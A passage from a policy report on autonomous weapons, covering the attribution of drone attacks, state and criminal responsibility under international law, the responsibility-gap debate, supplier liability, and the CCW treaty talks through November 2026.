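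The evidence is open to question because the investigators relied on Emirati forces for where and when each drone was captured, and the Emirates were fighting the Houthis and helped pay for the publication. This is less of a problem for the matching numbers, which were on the objects themselves. The numbers are strong evidence that Iran supplied the seven drones, but they can't show who launched any of them or whether Iran influenced the choice of targets.

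Tracing has also shown that the country where a part was made is weak evidence of who supplied the weapon. Conflict Armament Research's *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* covers more than 800 missile and drone components seized in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025. Only 5% came from Iran, and the rest came from 16 other countries and territories (AlTaher, 2026, *Houthis expand arsenal with drones and missiles from Iran*). But the labels matching parts to missiles used the missiles' Iranian names instead of the Houthis' own, which is better evidence of the sponsor than where the parts were made. Similarly, the American computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones don't suggest that the United States supplied the drones.

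### The attacks on Kurdistan's oil fields

In mid-July 2025, explosive drones struck several oil fields in the Kurdistan region of northern Iraq over a few days and cut the region's output by roughly half. No group claimed responsibility. Kurdish officials blamed militias aligned with Iran but paid by the Iraqi government. Baghdad had rejected a similar Kurdish accusation earlier that month.

Iraq's government was also investigating drone attacks on its own military radar sites in June. It announced that those drones were foreign-made and had taken off inside Iraq, and that it had identified the people involved, but it did not name them. No one seems to have published a finding, with evidence, that a particular group attacked the oil fields.

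Autonomy probably had nothing to do with this. An oil field does not move, so a drone can reach it using stored coordinates, and no public evidence suggests that these drones selected their own targets. Wreckage from a foreign model would narrow the list of suspects only slightly if several militias had the same supplier. The most useful missing evidence would link particular people to a launch site. Officials may have had that evidence but decided that naming a powerful militia was too dangerous, in which case better forensics would not have helped.

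The legal consequences depend on who was behind the attacks. The militias' umbrella organisation, the Popular Mobilisation Forces, is formally part of Iraq's armed forces. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do in their official role, even when they disobey orders. If one of the organisation's units attacked the fields in that role, Iraq would be responsible for the damage to foreign companies there. Holding Iran responsible would instead require proof of how far it controlled the militia.

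### When a state answers for a group it supplies

The leading case on this kind of control is the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). In the 1980s, the United States financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that the United States would be responsible for the contras' violations of the laws of war only if it had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations occurred. The court found that even a decisive American role in selecting the contras' targets and planning their operations was not enough, on the evidence before it, to meet this test.

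*Determining U.S. Responsibility for Contra Operations Under International Law* emphasises that the court based this result on insufficient evidence. A sponsor that gave detailed orders but kept no discoverable record of them might therefore escape responsibility too. The United States still lost much of the case, because arming and training the contras was its own act and breached its duty not to intervene in Nicaragua.

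Judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test in 1999, in the appeal of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes. They had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army was acting for Yugoslavia, which determined whether the war was international and which rules applied. They held that a state's "overall control" of an organised armed group was enough to show that the group was acting for it. The state must help organise, coordinate or plan the group's military activity, in addition to financing and equipping it, but does not have to order particular attacks.

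The International Court of Justice rejected the overall control test for state responsibility in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, though it accepted that the test might be suitable for deciding whether a war is international. A government that sues a sponsor there will therefore have to prove effective control. Critics find this standard too generous to sponsors, which can supply a brutal group and avoid asking about its operations. The main argument for the standard is that overall control could make a state answer for crimes it neither ordered nor knew about.

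Suppose a state gives an insurgent group 200 self-directed drones and trains its crews, but the group alone decides where and when to launch the drones. The table shows how the two tests would probably apply and what would change the result.

| What the sponsor does | Effective control of the attack? | Overall control of the group? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies the drones and trains the crews | No | No |
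| Also installs a fixed list of target types | Probably not | Probably not |
| Also helps plan the group's campaign | Probably not | Probably yes |
| Also has to approve each launch | Probably yes | Yes |

Self-directed drones differ from rifles in the second row. A sponsor that writes the list of target types has helped decide what every drone will strike, months before anyone launches it, which arguably gives the sponsor a share in each operation. But the group still chooses the place and time, which largely determine who gets hurt. The contras' case suggests that even choosing targets may not make a sponsor responsible, and writing a list of target types gives it less influence than that.

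The result could change if the group needed something from the sponsor for each attack, such as a new mission file or permission to launch, because the sponsor could then stop a particular strike by refusing. Records of who prepared each mission would help a government prove effective control much more than another matching gyroscope would.

AlTaher describes the Houthis as highly dependent on Iran's supply network, while the Houthis present themselves as Iran's ally and not its proxy. Dependence on a supplier does not by itself satisfy either test. A state can also be held responsible for a group so completely dependent on it that the group is in effect part of the state, but courts have set a very high threshold for this. A sponsor that is not held responsible for the strikes may still have broken an arms embargo or its own duty to ensure respect for the laws of war.

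### The duties of whoever launches a drone

International humanitarian law imposes three main duties on anyone who plans or launches an attack in an armed conflict. **Distinction** means directing attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. **Proportionality** rules out an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. **Precaution** means doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

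The law professor Schmitt (2013) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* that the duty of precaution makes it unlawful to use an autonomous drone if a remotely piloted one would do the job equally well with less expected harm to civilians and no significant extra risk to its operator. He concedes that this rule is flexible because it depends on what is feasible. Under heavy jamming, for example, an army can say that a piloted drone would not have reached the target. The rule can also favour an autonomous weapon if it would put fewer civilians at risk than the alternatives.

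A state can breach these duties without anyone committing a crime. Article 30 of the International Criminal Court (ICC) statute normally requires intent and knowledge for a conviction. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have read the quoted phrase as requiring near certainty, so knowingly taking a serious risk is generally not enough.

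This standard fits badly with weapons whose errors are statistical. Suppose tests show that each launch of a drone has a 5% chance of killing a civilian. Someone who launches one drone is far from certain that a civilian will die. If a commander orders 100 launches and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one civilian death is over 99%. It seems unsettled whether a court would look at each launch or the whole series. Prosecutors would also have to show more than a foreseeable death, since the law accepts some civilian deaths in attacks on military targets.

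Under Article 28, military commanders are also responsible for crimes by forces under their effective command and control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is easier to prove than intent. But the rule covers only crimes committed by other people, and a drone is not a subordinate. If no soldier committed a crime in preparing or launching the drone, the commander may not be liable under this rule. Prosecutors would then have to show that the commander committed a crime personally, for example by ordering the launch.

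### The responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that with sufficiently autonomous weapons it could become unfair to hold anyone responsible. In his example, an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It does this for a reason and not by mistake, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who bombed them for the same reason would face a war crimes charge.

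Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be blamed. The programmers may have warned the army about the risk, and they can't predict or control a machine that learns from experience. The commander didn't control the decision either, and the more the machine chooses for itself, the less fair it is to punish the person who sent it. The machine can't be blamed because punishment requires something that can suffer. Yet Sparrow holds that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, out of respect for the person killed. Using such weapons would therefore wrong either their victims or the officer who takes the blame.

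He compares the machines to child soldiers, who act with enough independence that their commanders don't fully control them but understand too little to bear full responsibility themselves. The comparison also helps answer an objection from *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later article in the same journal, which denies that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. The article argues that it is incoherent to treat a machine as making real decisions for which it is not responsible. Child soldiers suggest that beings with minds, at least, can make real decisions without being responsible for them.

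Sparrow himself makes a concession that matters more for present drones. He writes that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that nobody can reliably predict what it will do, it may be close enough to long-range artillery to be treated the same way. A commander who orders an artillery attack accepts the risk of a stray shell and remains responsible if it kills the wrong people. Every drone described in this report so far is autonomous only in that limited sense. Software that compares shapes in a picture with stored categories has no reasons of its own for killing anyone, so the responsibility gap in its original form does not yet arise.

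Schmitt's reply, which concerns the law more than moral philosophy, is that people remain accountable for their earlier decisions even when no human makes the final decision to attack. A person who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is accountable for them. So is an operator who uses a weapon that can't distinguish civilians from combatants in an area where both are present. Commanders are accountable if they ordered the attack, or if they knew or should have known that a weapon was programmed to commit war crimes and did nothing.

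This covers the most blatant cases well. But Schmitt describes the operator's offence as the war crime of indiscriminate attack, and the ICC's statute has no separate crime of that name. Prosecutors there would usually have to prove that the operator meant to attack civilians or knew that the attack would cause clearly excessive harm. National courts and other tribunals can sometimes convict for recklessness, so the result may depend on which court tries the case.

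Other replies try to allocate responsibility in advance. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can already divide it among the people who contributed to an attack. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that the holder of a prestigious office could agree beforehand to answer for whatever the machines do. This would give bereaved families someone to hold to account and might make the office-holder more cautious. But it would be a poor basis for a prison sentence, because criminal law generally punishes people for what they did and knew, and someone can accept blame without being guilty.

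Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that once jamming has cut a drone off, only what people did before launch can count towards their liability. Nobody can verify what the drone detects or attacks while it is cut off, and sometimes nobody can do so afterwards. Because evidence is missing and the rule about intent is strict, a commander whose drone "kills unforeseeably in an unobserved window" is unlikely to face prosecution, which leaves a responsibility gap even if the drone cannot think.

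This argument depends heavily on the word "unforeseeably". A gunner whose shell kills someone in a way nobody could have foreseen would probably escape conviction too. The argument is stronger for deaths that were foreseeable but far from certain, as one would expect with imperfect recognition software. It also implies that officers have an incentive not to learn what earlier drones hit, because they can then more easily deny knowing that the next one was likely to hit civilians. A duty to investigate the results of unobserved strikes would make that excuse less convincing.

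### Who could answer for the Zaporizhzhia deaths

Castellanos-Jankiewicz applies the argument to the three people killed at the gas station in July 2026: "Who intended those deaths? The drone operators selected a target category, not a victim." That is true, but it omits the operators' earlier choice of that gas station.

If the Ukrainian account of the wreckage and the waves of Molniya drones is broadly right, there is little doubt that Russian forces launched the drone. Russia is automatically responsible for the acts of its armed forces, so the control tests from Nicaragua and Tadić are not needed. Convicting a person is harder and depends first on whether the gas station was a lawful target.

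If the station was purely civilian, sending an explosive drone to it was an attack on a civilian object. The ICC's statute makes it a crime to direct such an attack intentionally. Prosecutors would need to prove that whoever chose the station knew it was civilian, but not that the attacker chose a victim or that the weapon hit its target. The drone's failure to get around a building would not be a defence, and which tank the software selected would hardly matter.

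The station might instead have been a military objective, perhaps because it supplied army vehicles. Destroying it would then have had to offer a definite military advantage, and the deaths would raise the question of proportionality. ICC prosecutors would have to prove that the attacker knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. The deaths were easy to foresee, because people are usually present at a city gas station and exploding propane tanks obviously endanger them. Proving that the attacker knew the deaths would be excessive is harder, as it would be with an ordinary missile.

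None of the three theories gives the software a decisive role here. Sparrow's responsibility gap doesn't arise, because the drone resembles artillery, which he concedes leaves no such gap. Schmitt's approach assigns responsibility to whoever selected the station and ordered the attack. The concern about unobserved strikes applies to the last few seconds, when the drone may have misidentified something, but a prosecutor could build most of the case on decisions made before launch.

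The larger obstacle is that no public account names the people who made those decisions. Even if investigators identify them, they are presumably in Russia or in territory it controls. In a comparable situation in 2024, the ICC issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian commanders and officials over missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid, without first having to identify whoever launched each missile. None of the four has stood trial. If Russia has been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, investigators might similarly look for whoever approved the tests and chose the kinds of target.

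The software would matter much more in a different case. Suppose an officer sends an honestly tested drone to search an evacuated stretch of front for armoured vehicles, and it destroys an ambulance that had entered the area to collect wounded soldiers. The officer chose a lawful type of target and had decent grounds to believe no civilians were present. The officer would probably not be convicted, and it isn't obvious that they should be. If the same software had destroyed three ambulances the previous week and the officer knew, most people would judge the launch very differently, though Article 30 might still protect the officer. Castellanos-Jankiewicz is right that there is a gap in cases like that one.

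### When the attacker is a criminal

In an international armed conflict, a soldier who kills an enemy soldier within the laws of war commits no crime, so a court has to examine what the soldier attacked and why. A gang member who kills a rival with a drone lacks this legal protection, as does an insurgent in a civil war, and most countries treat such killings as murder.

Someone who launches an armed autonomous drone will rarely escape liability by arguing that the drone selected the victim. Murder laws differ between countries, but many cover a person who intends to kill anybody at all, or who shows extreme indifference to whether people die, as when someone leaves a bomb in a market without choosing the victims. If the drone misses, prosecutors may be able to charge attempted murder or causing an explosion. Terrorism charges often require an aim such as intimidating the public or coercing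 a government, so they would fit an attack on a crowd better than the killing of a business rival.

Proving who carried out an attack matters much more than proving what the drone did on its own. The useful evidence is mostly what police ordinarily collect, such as purchases, messages, phone locations, fingerprints and accounts from witnesses who saw the launch. Registration and identification signals may connect a lawfully bought drone to its owner. A gang may divide the work, with one person buying the parts, another preparing the software and a third launching the drone, but laws on conspiracy and complicity allow courts to convict people who share a plan.

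The software can still be important in a few situations as evidence of what a person intended or knew. A defendant might claim that the drone was only meant to film a rival's house, and a target list that included people would be strong evidence against that. Or one member of a gang might have supplied a program without knowing its purpose. In these cases, investigators would examine the software much as they would examine a text message.

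Where a criminal group is also a party to an armed conflict, as some Colombian groups are, prosecutors may be able to choose between charging war crimes and charging ordinary offences such as murder, which will often be easier to prove. But a cartel's members may be as hard to arrest as Russian officers, and identifying them does not help much if the local police work for the cartel.

### The liability of makers and suppliers

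Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants companies that build autonomous weapons to be liable for the harm they cause, and objects that states' draft text assigns these companies no responsibility. Existing law can already hold some of them responsible, but usually only if they knew what they were contributing to. The best-known example is Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader convicted in 2005 of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq chemicals that went into poison gas. He had kept supplying them when he knew what they were for.

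The maker of a general-purpose part is much less directly involved in the crime. The Insider describes the computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones as civilian modules for robotics and computer vision that cost several hundred dollars. Nvidia said it could not track each one after resale. Conflict Armament Research notes that finding a company's parts in a weapon doesn't imply wrongdoing by the company. Some of the people who bring parts to the Houthis may also not know that they are carrying anything illicit, according to The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains*.

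In December 2025, Ukrainian civilians filed suit in Texas against several American chip companies and a distributor, alleging that they had ignored signs that their products were reaching Russian and Iranian weapons. Mexico's case against American gun makers suggests how hard it can be to establish that a company knew enough to be liable. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously in June 2025 that the case could not proceed, because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the companies had aided illegal sales to traffickers. Knowing in general that some dealers sold to criminals was not enough. A company would be in a much weaker position if it kept supplying a particular reseller after a trace request had identified that reseller.

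The United States designated several Mexican cartels as foreign terrorist organisations in February 2025, so knowingly giving them material support, which could include drones or training, is a serious federal crime. Prosecutors don't have to link the support to a particular attack.

Under **product liability**, a victim generally doesn't have to prove that the maker knew about a defect, but does have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A drone that hits the target a murderer chose has no defect in the usual sense. A bystander attacked by a commercial drone because of faulty recognition software would have a stronger claim. A new European Union directive expressly treats software as a product and is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. But it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which a small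 armed group might well use.

US law often protects a military contractor from liability if it built equipment to the government's specifications and warned the government of known dangers. One justification is that the government decided what to buy and may have accepted the risk. But the protection also weakens one incentive to find errors before a weapon reaches the field. A contractor that hid poor test results would have a weaker defence, and so might one whose software update introduced a fault the government had never reviewed.

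Governments can also penalise suppliers without a trial. In October 2025, the US Commerce Department blacklisted 15 Chinese companies for facilitating sales of drone components to groups including the Houthis, according to DroneXL's *Yemen Seizes Drone Factory Equipment for Houthis* (2025). Component tracing is well suited to supporting such measures. In 2023, Conflict Armament Research identified an Iranian company, Sarmad Electronic Sepahan, as the maker of two types of component in drones that Russia had used in Ukraine. The company was not on UN, European Union or US sanctions lists at the time. A government could use this finding to restrict the company's trade, even though it could not show who had launched any of the drones.

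## Treaty talks on autonomous weapons

For more than a decade, states have been discussing whether to agree on which autonomous weapons armed forces may use, and how. Most of these talks have taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026, its parties decided to draft an instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding.

### How the CCW makes decisions

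The CCW dates from 1980. The convention contains general provisions, and its five protocols deal with particular weapons or their effects, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably become a sixth protocol.

The 128 parties decide by consensus and do not fall back on a vote, so any one government can block a proposal by formally objecting. The expert group also adopts its reports by consensus, according to the *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022).

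A state that opposes a ban has a reason to veto it early, because a widely accepted ban would put pressure even on countries that don't join and on their suppliers. This applies to Russia, although a new protocol binds only the states that join it and Russia could let other countries adopt one and stay out.

The advantage of the consensus rule is that any agreement would have the support of the armies most likely to use these weapons. The parties include all the major military powers, as the expert group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, noted in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The drawback is that a few states can hold up everyone else, which Varella (2024) calls "the minority rule" in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW*.

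Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the CCW had not passed any new laws regulating weapons in 30 years. This overlooks the 2003 protocol on explosives left behind after fighting. The last protocol to ban a type of weapon was the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers.

### The talks since 2013

The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016. They then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group's work led to 11 non-binding guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them.

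In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same draft without either side conceding what it was for. The group spent 30 days in formal meetings on the draft over three years.

Support for turning the draft into negotiations grew quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them, slightly more than half the membership. The CCW decides by consensus, so a majority is not enough to open negotiations.

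The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Robert in den Bosch said in March that states would realistically miss that deadline, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. Even the non-binding report was difficult to finish. On the last evening, with the text still unsettled, in den Bosch proposed that delegates "stop the clock" and reconvene at 7.30 p.m.

### What the expert group's text asks for

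UNODA lists the adopted report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The report developed from the December 2025 draft but may not include every clause in it.

Hours before the group adopted the report, in den Bosch put on record how the group understood paragraph 25, which describes the weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, the test is what a system "is capable of", regardless of its designers' intentions or its main function. A weapon still counts if people set a category of targets and the system determines which objects in that category to strike. The case is different if the crew or planners have themselves picked out a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation.

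According to another United Nations transcript, Nigeria supported this approach because it does not depend on any one technology. But states may still read the paragraph differently. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) asks in its subtitle whether the group reached "Consensus Without Agreement?" The transcripts are not official records, and individual words may be wrong because speech recognition software produced them.

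The December draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems prohibits using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with international humanitarian law. It also prohibits attacks on civilians. These clauses mostly repeat existing law.

Another clause prohibits using a weapon if its user cannot anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. It could matter more for drones, because a commander who does not know how often the recognition software makes mistakes in a particular city can hardly anticipate what the drone will hit. But the clause does not set an acceptable error rate.

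Under the draft, states were also not to manufacture, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. On 3 September, in den Bosch deleted a paragraph, almost certainly this one, that Austria described as covering "manufacturing and other issues". Some delegations objected to "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and in den Bosch feared that "should" would weaken states' existing duties, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

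The December draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It says states should review a weapon's legality, test it in realistic conditions and train its operators before using it. They should also limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. During use, the weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person, and people should be able to deactivate it in time or it should be able to disable itself.

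Some of this became weaker in 2026. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. South Korea's 한겨레21, in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), reported that wording on human control and protection had disappeared. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, however, in den Bosch told delegates preparing for the Review Conference that the adopted report still required human judgement and control and specified how people should exercise them. Both accounts can be true if the report kept the general requirement but lost some of the detail.

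Türkiye, where the Kargu-2 is made, joined the consensus based on its own interpretation of the text. It stated that the references to human control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

Even critics thought the result was good enough to build on. Switzerland called the 3 September draft a minimum basis for moving forward, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the final text understated states' progress but was enough to start negotiations.

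### A drone that loses its link after launch

Under the chair's reading, whether the text covers a drone depends on what the drone can do by itself, not on whether it has lost the link.

| After the link drops | Does the description cover the drone? |
|---|---|
| A remotely piloted drone with no guidance software crashes or misses | No |
| An assisted drone follows the truck its pilot marked, and can do nothing else | No |
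| An assisted drone loses the truck and can lock on to another vehicle | Probably, because it is capable of selecting a target |
| A drone keeps looking for a particular formation that its crew picked out | Probably not, as long as it can strike only that formation |
| A self-directed drone keeps searching for any tank | Yes, and it did before the link dropped |

The third row could cover many drones that armies call assisted. If the software can choose a substitute target, the drone has the relevant capability on every flight, even when its pilot never loses contact. It is less clear whether the row covers a drone if the manufacturer has switched that function off or could add it with an update. Auterion says its technology can already run the whole process without human approval, and a government could argue either way about whether such a drone is "capable" while the approval step is switched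 on.

The fourth row does not solve the problem of the scattered tanks, because the chair's example does not specify how long a choice of formation lasts.

Even if the text covers the drone, it does not require a working link to an operator. The December draft asks that a weapon can be deactivated in a timely manner "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy or disable itself. A drone cut off by jamming would not comply if both were required, but the "or" lets it comply with just a self-disabling timer. The draft therefore permits a period in which no one is observing the weapon. It asks states to limit the duration but lets each state set the limit, whether ten minutes or ten hours.

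### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference ran from 16 November until just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The parties gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument by consensus. Once the drafting is finished, the parties will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, JURIST reported.

Accounts of this decision differ sharply in tone but agree on what the parties decided. Bot Mutiny reported in its headline that the talks had collapsed, while the Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The experts, who previously worked on elements of an instrument, will now draft the instrument itself, which is progress. But any party can still block the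 text in 2028 or insist that it be non-binding.

News outlets also differed on who was to blame. The Guardian stressed Russia's objections, the Swissinfo report that Ziegler quotes named the United States, and JURIST named both. Because the talks required consensus, either country's opposition would have been enough to block agreement.

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions, and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. It wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions". The November mandate goes somewhat further, so Russia also made some concessions.

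The United States preferred voluntary norms. In a 2024 submission to the UN, it argued that the group did not need a working definition because international humanitarian law applies to the use of any weapon, though it acknowledged that the lack of an agreed definition was causing confusion.

**China** supports developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. It supports only a narrow ban. In 2022 it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by characteristics that included being impossible to stop once started and learning in ways that exceed human expectations. The ban would probably not cover a drone with a timer and fixed software.

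**France and Germany**, with several other European states, proposed a two-tier approach in 2022 that would ban weapons that operate entirely outside human control and regulate other autonomous weapons. In September 2026 France said it could accept the expert group's text but stressed that it was not a treaty. **Britain** wanted a way forward that could "command broad support" within the CCW, and its September statement did not ask for a binding treaty.

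**Ukraine** has reasons both to support and to oppose limits. Limits that Russia obeyed would protect Ukrainian cities, but Ukraine is short of soldiers and has tested drones that select their own targets. Seven other states led the push for a binding treaty: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They wanted the parties to negotiate one within a year. Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would not settle the outstanding issues.

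In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. During the Review Conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument. The count of 98 is a better guide to support for a treaty, because a government can vote for a resolution without accepting any new obligation, but neither count shows how many states would ratify one.

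### The ICRC's proposal

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon and restricts the rest. It would ban weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and weapons that target people.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives exact wording for the second ban, which would prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and any whose target profile represents people. The quoted phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines.

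The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not pose a significant risk of violating the laws of war. The software would have to recognise civilians, as well as soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC also warns that police forces, criminals or terrorists might use these weapons, and that armed groups might acquire or modify them.

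For the remaining weapons, the ICRC wants limits on duration, area and scale, and would allow attacks only on objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets because of how people use them. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, for example, but the troops may have left by the time a drone arrives. The July 2026 draft left out this restriction. The ICRC says earlier versions included it, but the December draft uses only the phrase "military objects".

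The test near Bakhmut, if it happened as described, would violate the ban on targeting people. The drone attack on a gas station in Zaporizhzhia would not violate that ban, because no account describes the drone aiming at a person. It would be ruled out by the restriction to objects that are military by nature, since a gas station can be a military objective only because of its use or purpose.

This restriction would also be a serious military disadvantage, because it would bar autonomous drones from attacking the civilian vehicles that both armies in Ukraine use. An army could still attack them with piloted drones, but it wants autonomous ones because heavy jamming disrupts piloted drones. The restriction nevertheless seems justified while software cannot reliably tell a soldier's pickup from a farmer's.

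*Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's blog twelve days after the Review Conference, returns to the ban on targeting people.

### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of a treaty reasonably start from existing law. An indiscriminate attack is already unlawful whether a person or a machine selects the target, and states already have to review new weapons before using them, though not all accept the same detailed duty. Russia also says that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. If so, a treaty might stop law-abiding armies from using a more precise weapon while other armies ignored the ban. A definition written in 2028 might also fit the technology badly ten years later.

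Existing law was written for people who make judgements about particular attacks. It does not specify how long a drone may search without supervision, or how much a commander must know about its error rate. Austria fears a "myriad of national approaches". For example, two armies could apply the same duty of precaution to the same drone, and one might allow it ten minutes over an empty field while the other allowed three hours over a town.

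A treaty would be most useful if it answered such questions. The expert group's text mostly doesn't, so its critics are right that much of it adds little to existing law. That is a better reason to strengthen the text than to abandon it. The ICRC's two proposed bans would add something, because a commander could apply them without estimating probabilities.

### Negotiating outside the CCW

States that want a treaty can write one without Russia's consent. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban separately, and about 14 months later, in December 1997, they had a treaty ready to sign. More than 160 states have joined it. States can also go through the UN General Assembly, which adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on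 it.

A treaty negotiated outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) could be agreed faster and set stronger rules, and it could make manufacturers and investors wary even in countries that didn't join. It could also cover policing, which is mostly outside the CCW's scope. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, which was also negotiated outside the CCW. Russia has called discussing autonomous weapons in other forums "counterproductive", and Britain also prefers the CCW.

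The landmine ban has also become a less encouraging example. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have decided to leave it because they are worried about Russia. A government that leaves a ban on mines when it feels threatened may do the same with a ban on drones.

Compliance would also be harder to check than with mines, because inspectors can count mines and watch an army destroy them, but a drone that selects its own targets can look exactly like one that doesn't. Under an autonomous weapons treaty, states would need to keep records of software versions and missions, and share them after a suspicious strike. Türkiye has already stated that nothing in the expert group's report should require states to share source code or training data.

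A treaty negotiated outside the CCW therefore looks achievable, but at first it would mainly bind states that are not using these weapons in combat. Its supporters have to decide whether to start negotiating now or wait for the CCW's draft in 2028. The CCW's reluctant members might become more flexible if they thought they could lose control of the subject, though the landmine talks suggest that some would stay out.

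### Whether a treaty could reach non-state groups

Only states can join the CCW, but its rules can also bind armed groups. As first written, the convention mainly covered wars between states. In 2001 the parties amended Article 1 to extend the convention to armed conflicts within a country, where each side, including insurgents, must follow the rules. The amendment applies only to states that have accepted it. A new protocol may also set its own scope.

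The amended article excludes riots, "isolated and sporadic acts of violence" and similar disturbances. To decide whether violence amounts to an armed conflict, courts usually look at how intense the fighting is and how well organised the groups are. The war between JNIM and Sahel governments very probably counts as an armed conflict, as does the fighting between Colombia's army and the ELN.

Cartels are harder to classify. Long battles between well-organised cartels, or between a cartel and the army, may count as armed conflict. A gang's use of a drone to kill one business rival usually won't, even if the drone is as sophisticated as any used in Ukraine. In that case, the law on murder would apply instead of the CCW's rules.

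Armed groups may disobey a treaty even if it binds them. International humanitarian law already prohibits insurgents from attacking civilians, and many do so anyway. Groups that want recognition or foreign support may promise to give up a weapon, as dozens have done with anti-personnel mines through the Swiss organisation Geneva Call. Cartels have much less reason to make such a promise.

A treaty could probably do more by requiring states to secure their stockpiles, keep records of who holds autonomous weapons, and refuse transfers that are likely to reach armed groups. The expert group moved away from this approach when it dropped the paragraph on manufacturing and other issues. Armenia told the group that it would have welcomed language on transfer and diversion (the loss of weapons to unintended users).

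A treaty could also require states to make it a crime for anyone under their jurisdiction to build or use a prohibited weapon. The CCW's amended mine protocol and the landmine treaty already contain such duties, and the December draft would have required states to prevent and suppress violations by people under their jurisdiction. A separate offence would matter most before an attack, because police who found a drone programmed to search for people could charge its owner without proving whom it was meant to kill.

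Rules on secure storage and transfer work best for complete weapons that came from an army. They would do little to stop a group from combining an ordinary commercial drone with free recognition software, since neither is a weapon when the group obtains it. Stopping that group would depend on criminal law and on controls over the parts.

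## Controls on parts, software and airspace

A group that wants to attack with a shop-bought drone and free recognition software still has to buy the drone, obtain the software and fly to a target. Each step involves people who mostly follow the law, such as distributors, programmers and the police who watch the airspace. Governments can put duties on those people even if the attackers ignore every rule.

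Purchase controls work the same way whether a person or software will steer the drone. Many flight controls depend on finding the pilot or the pilot's radio signal, so they are much less effective against a drone that has neither.

### Range and payload limits on exports

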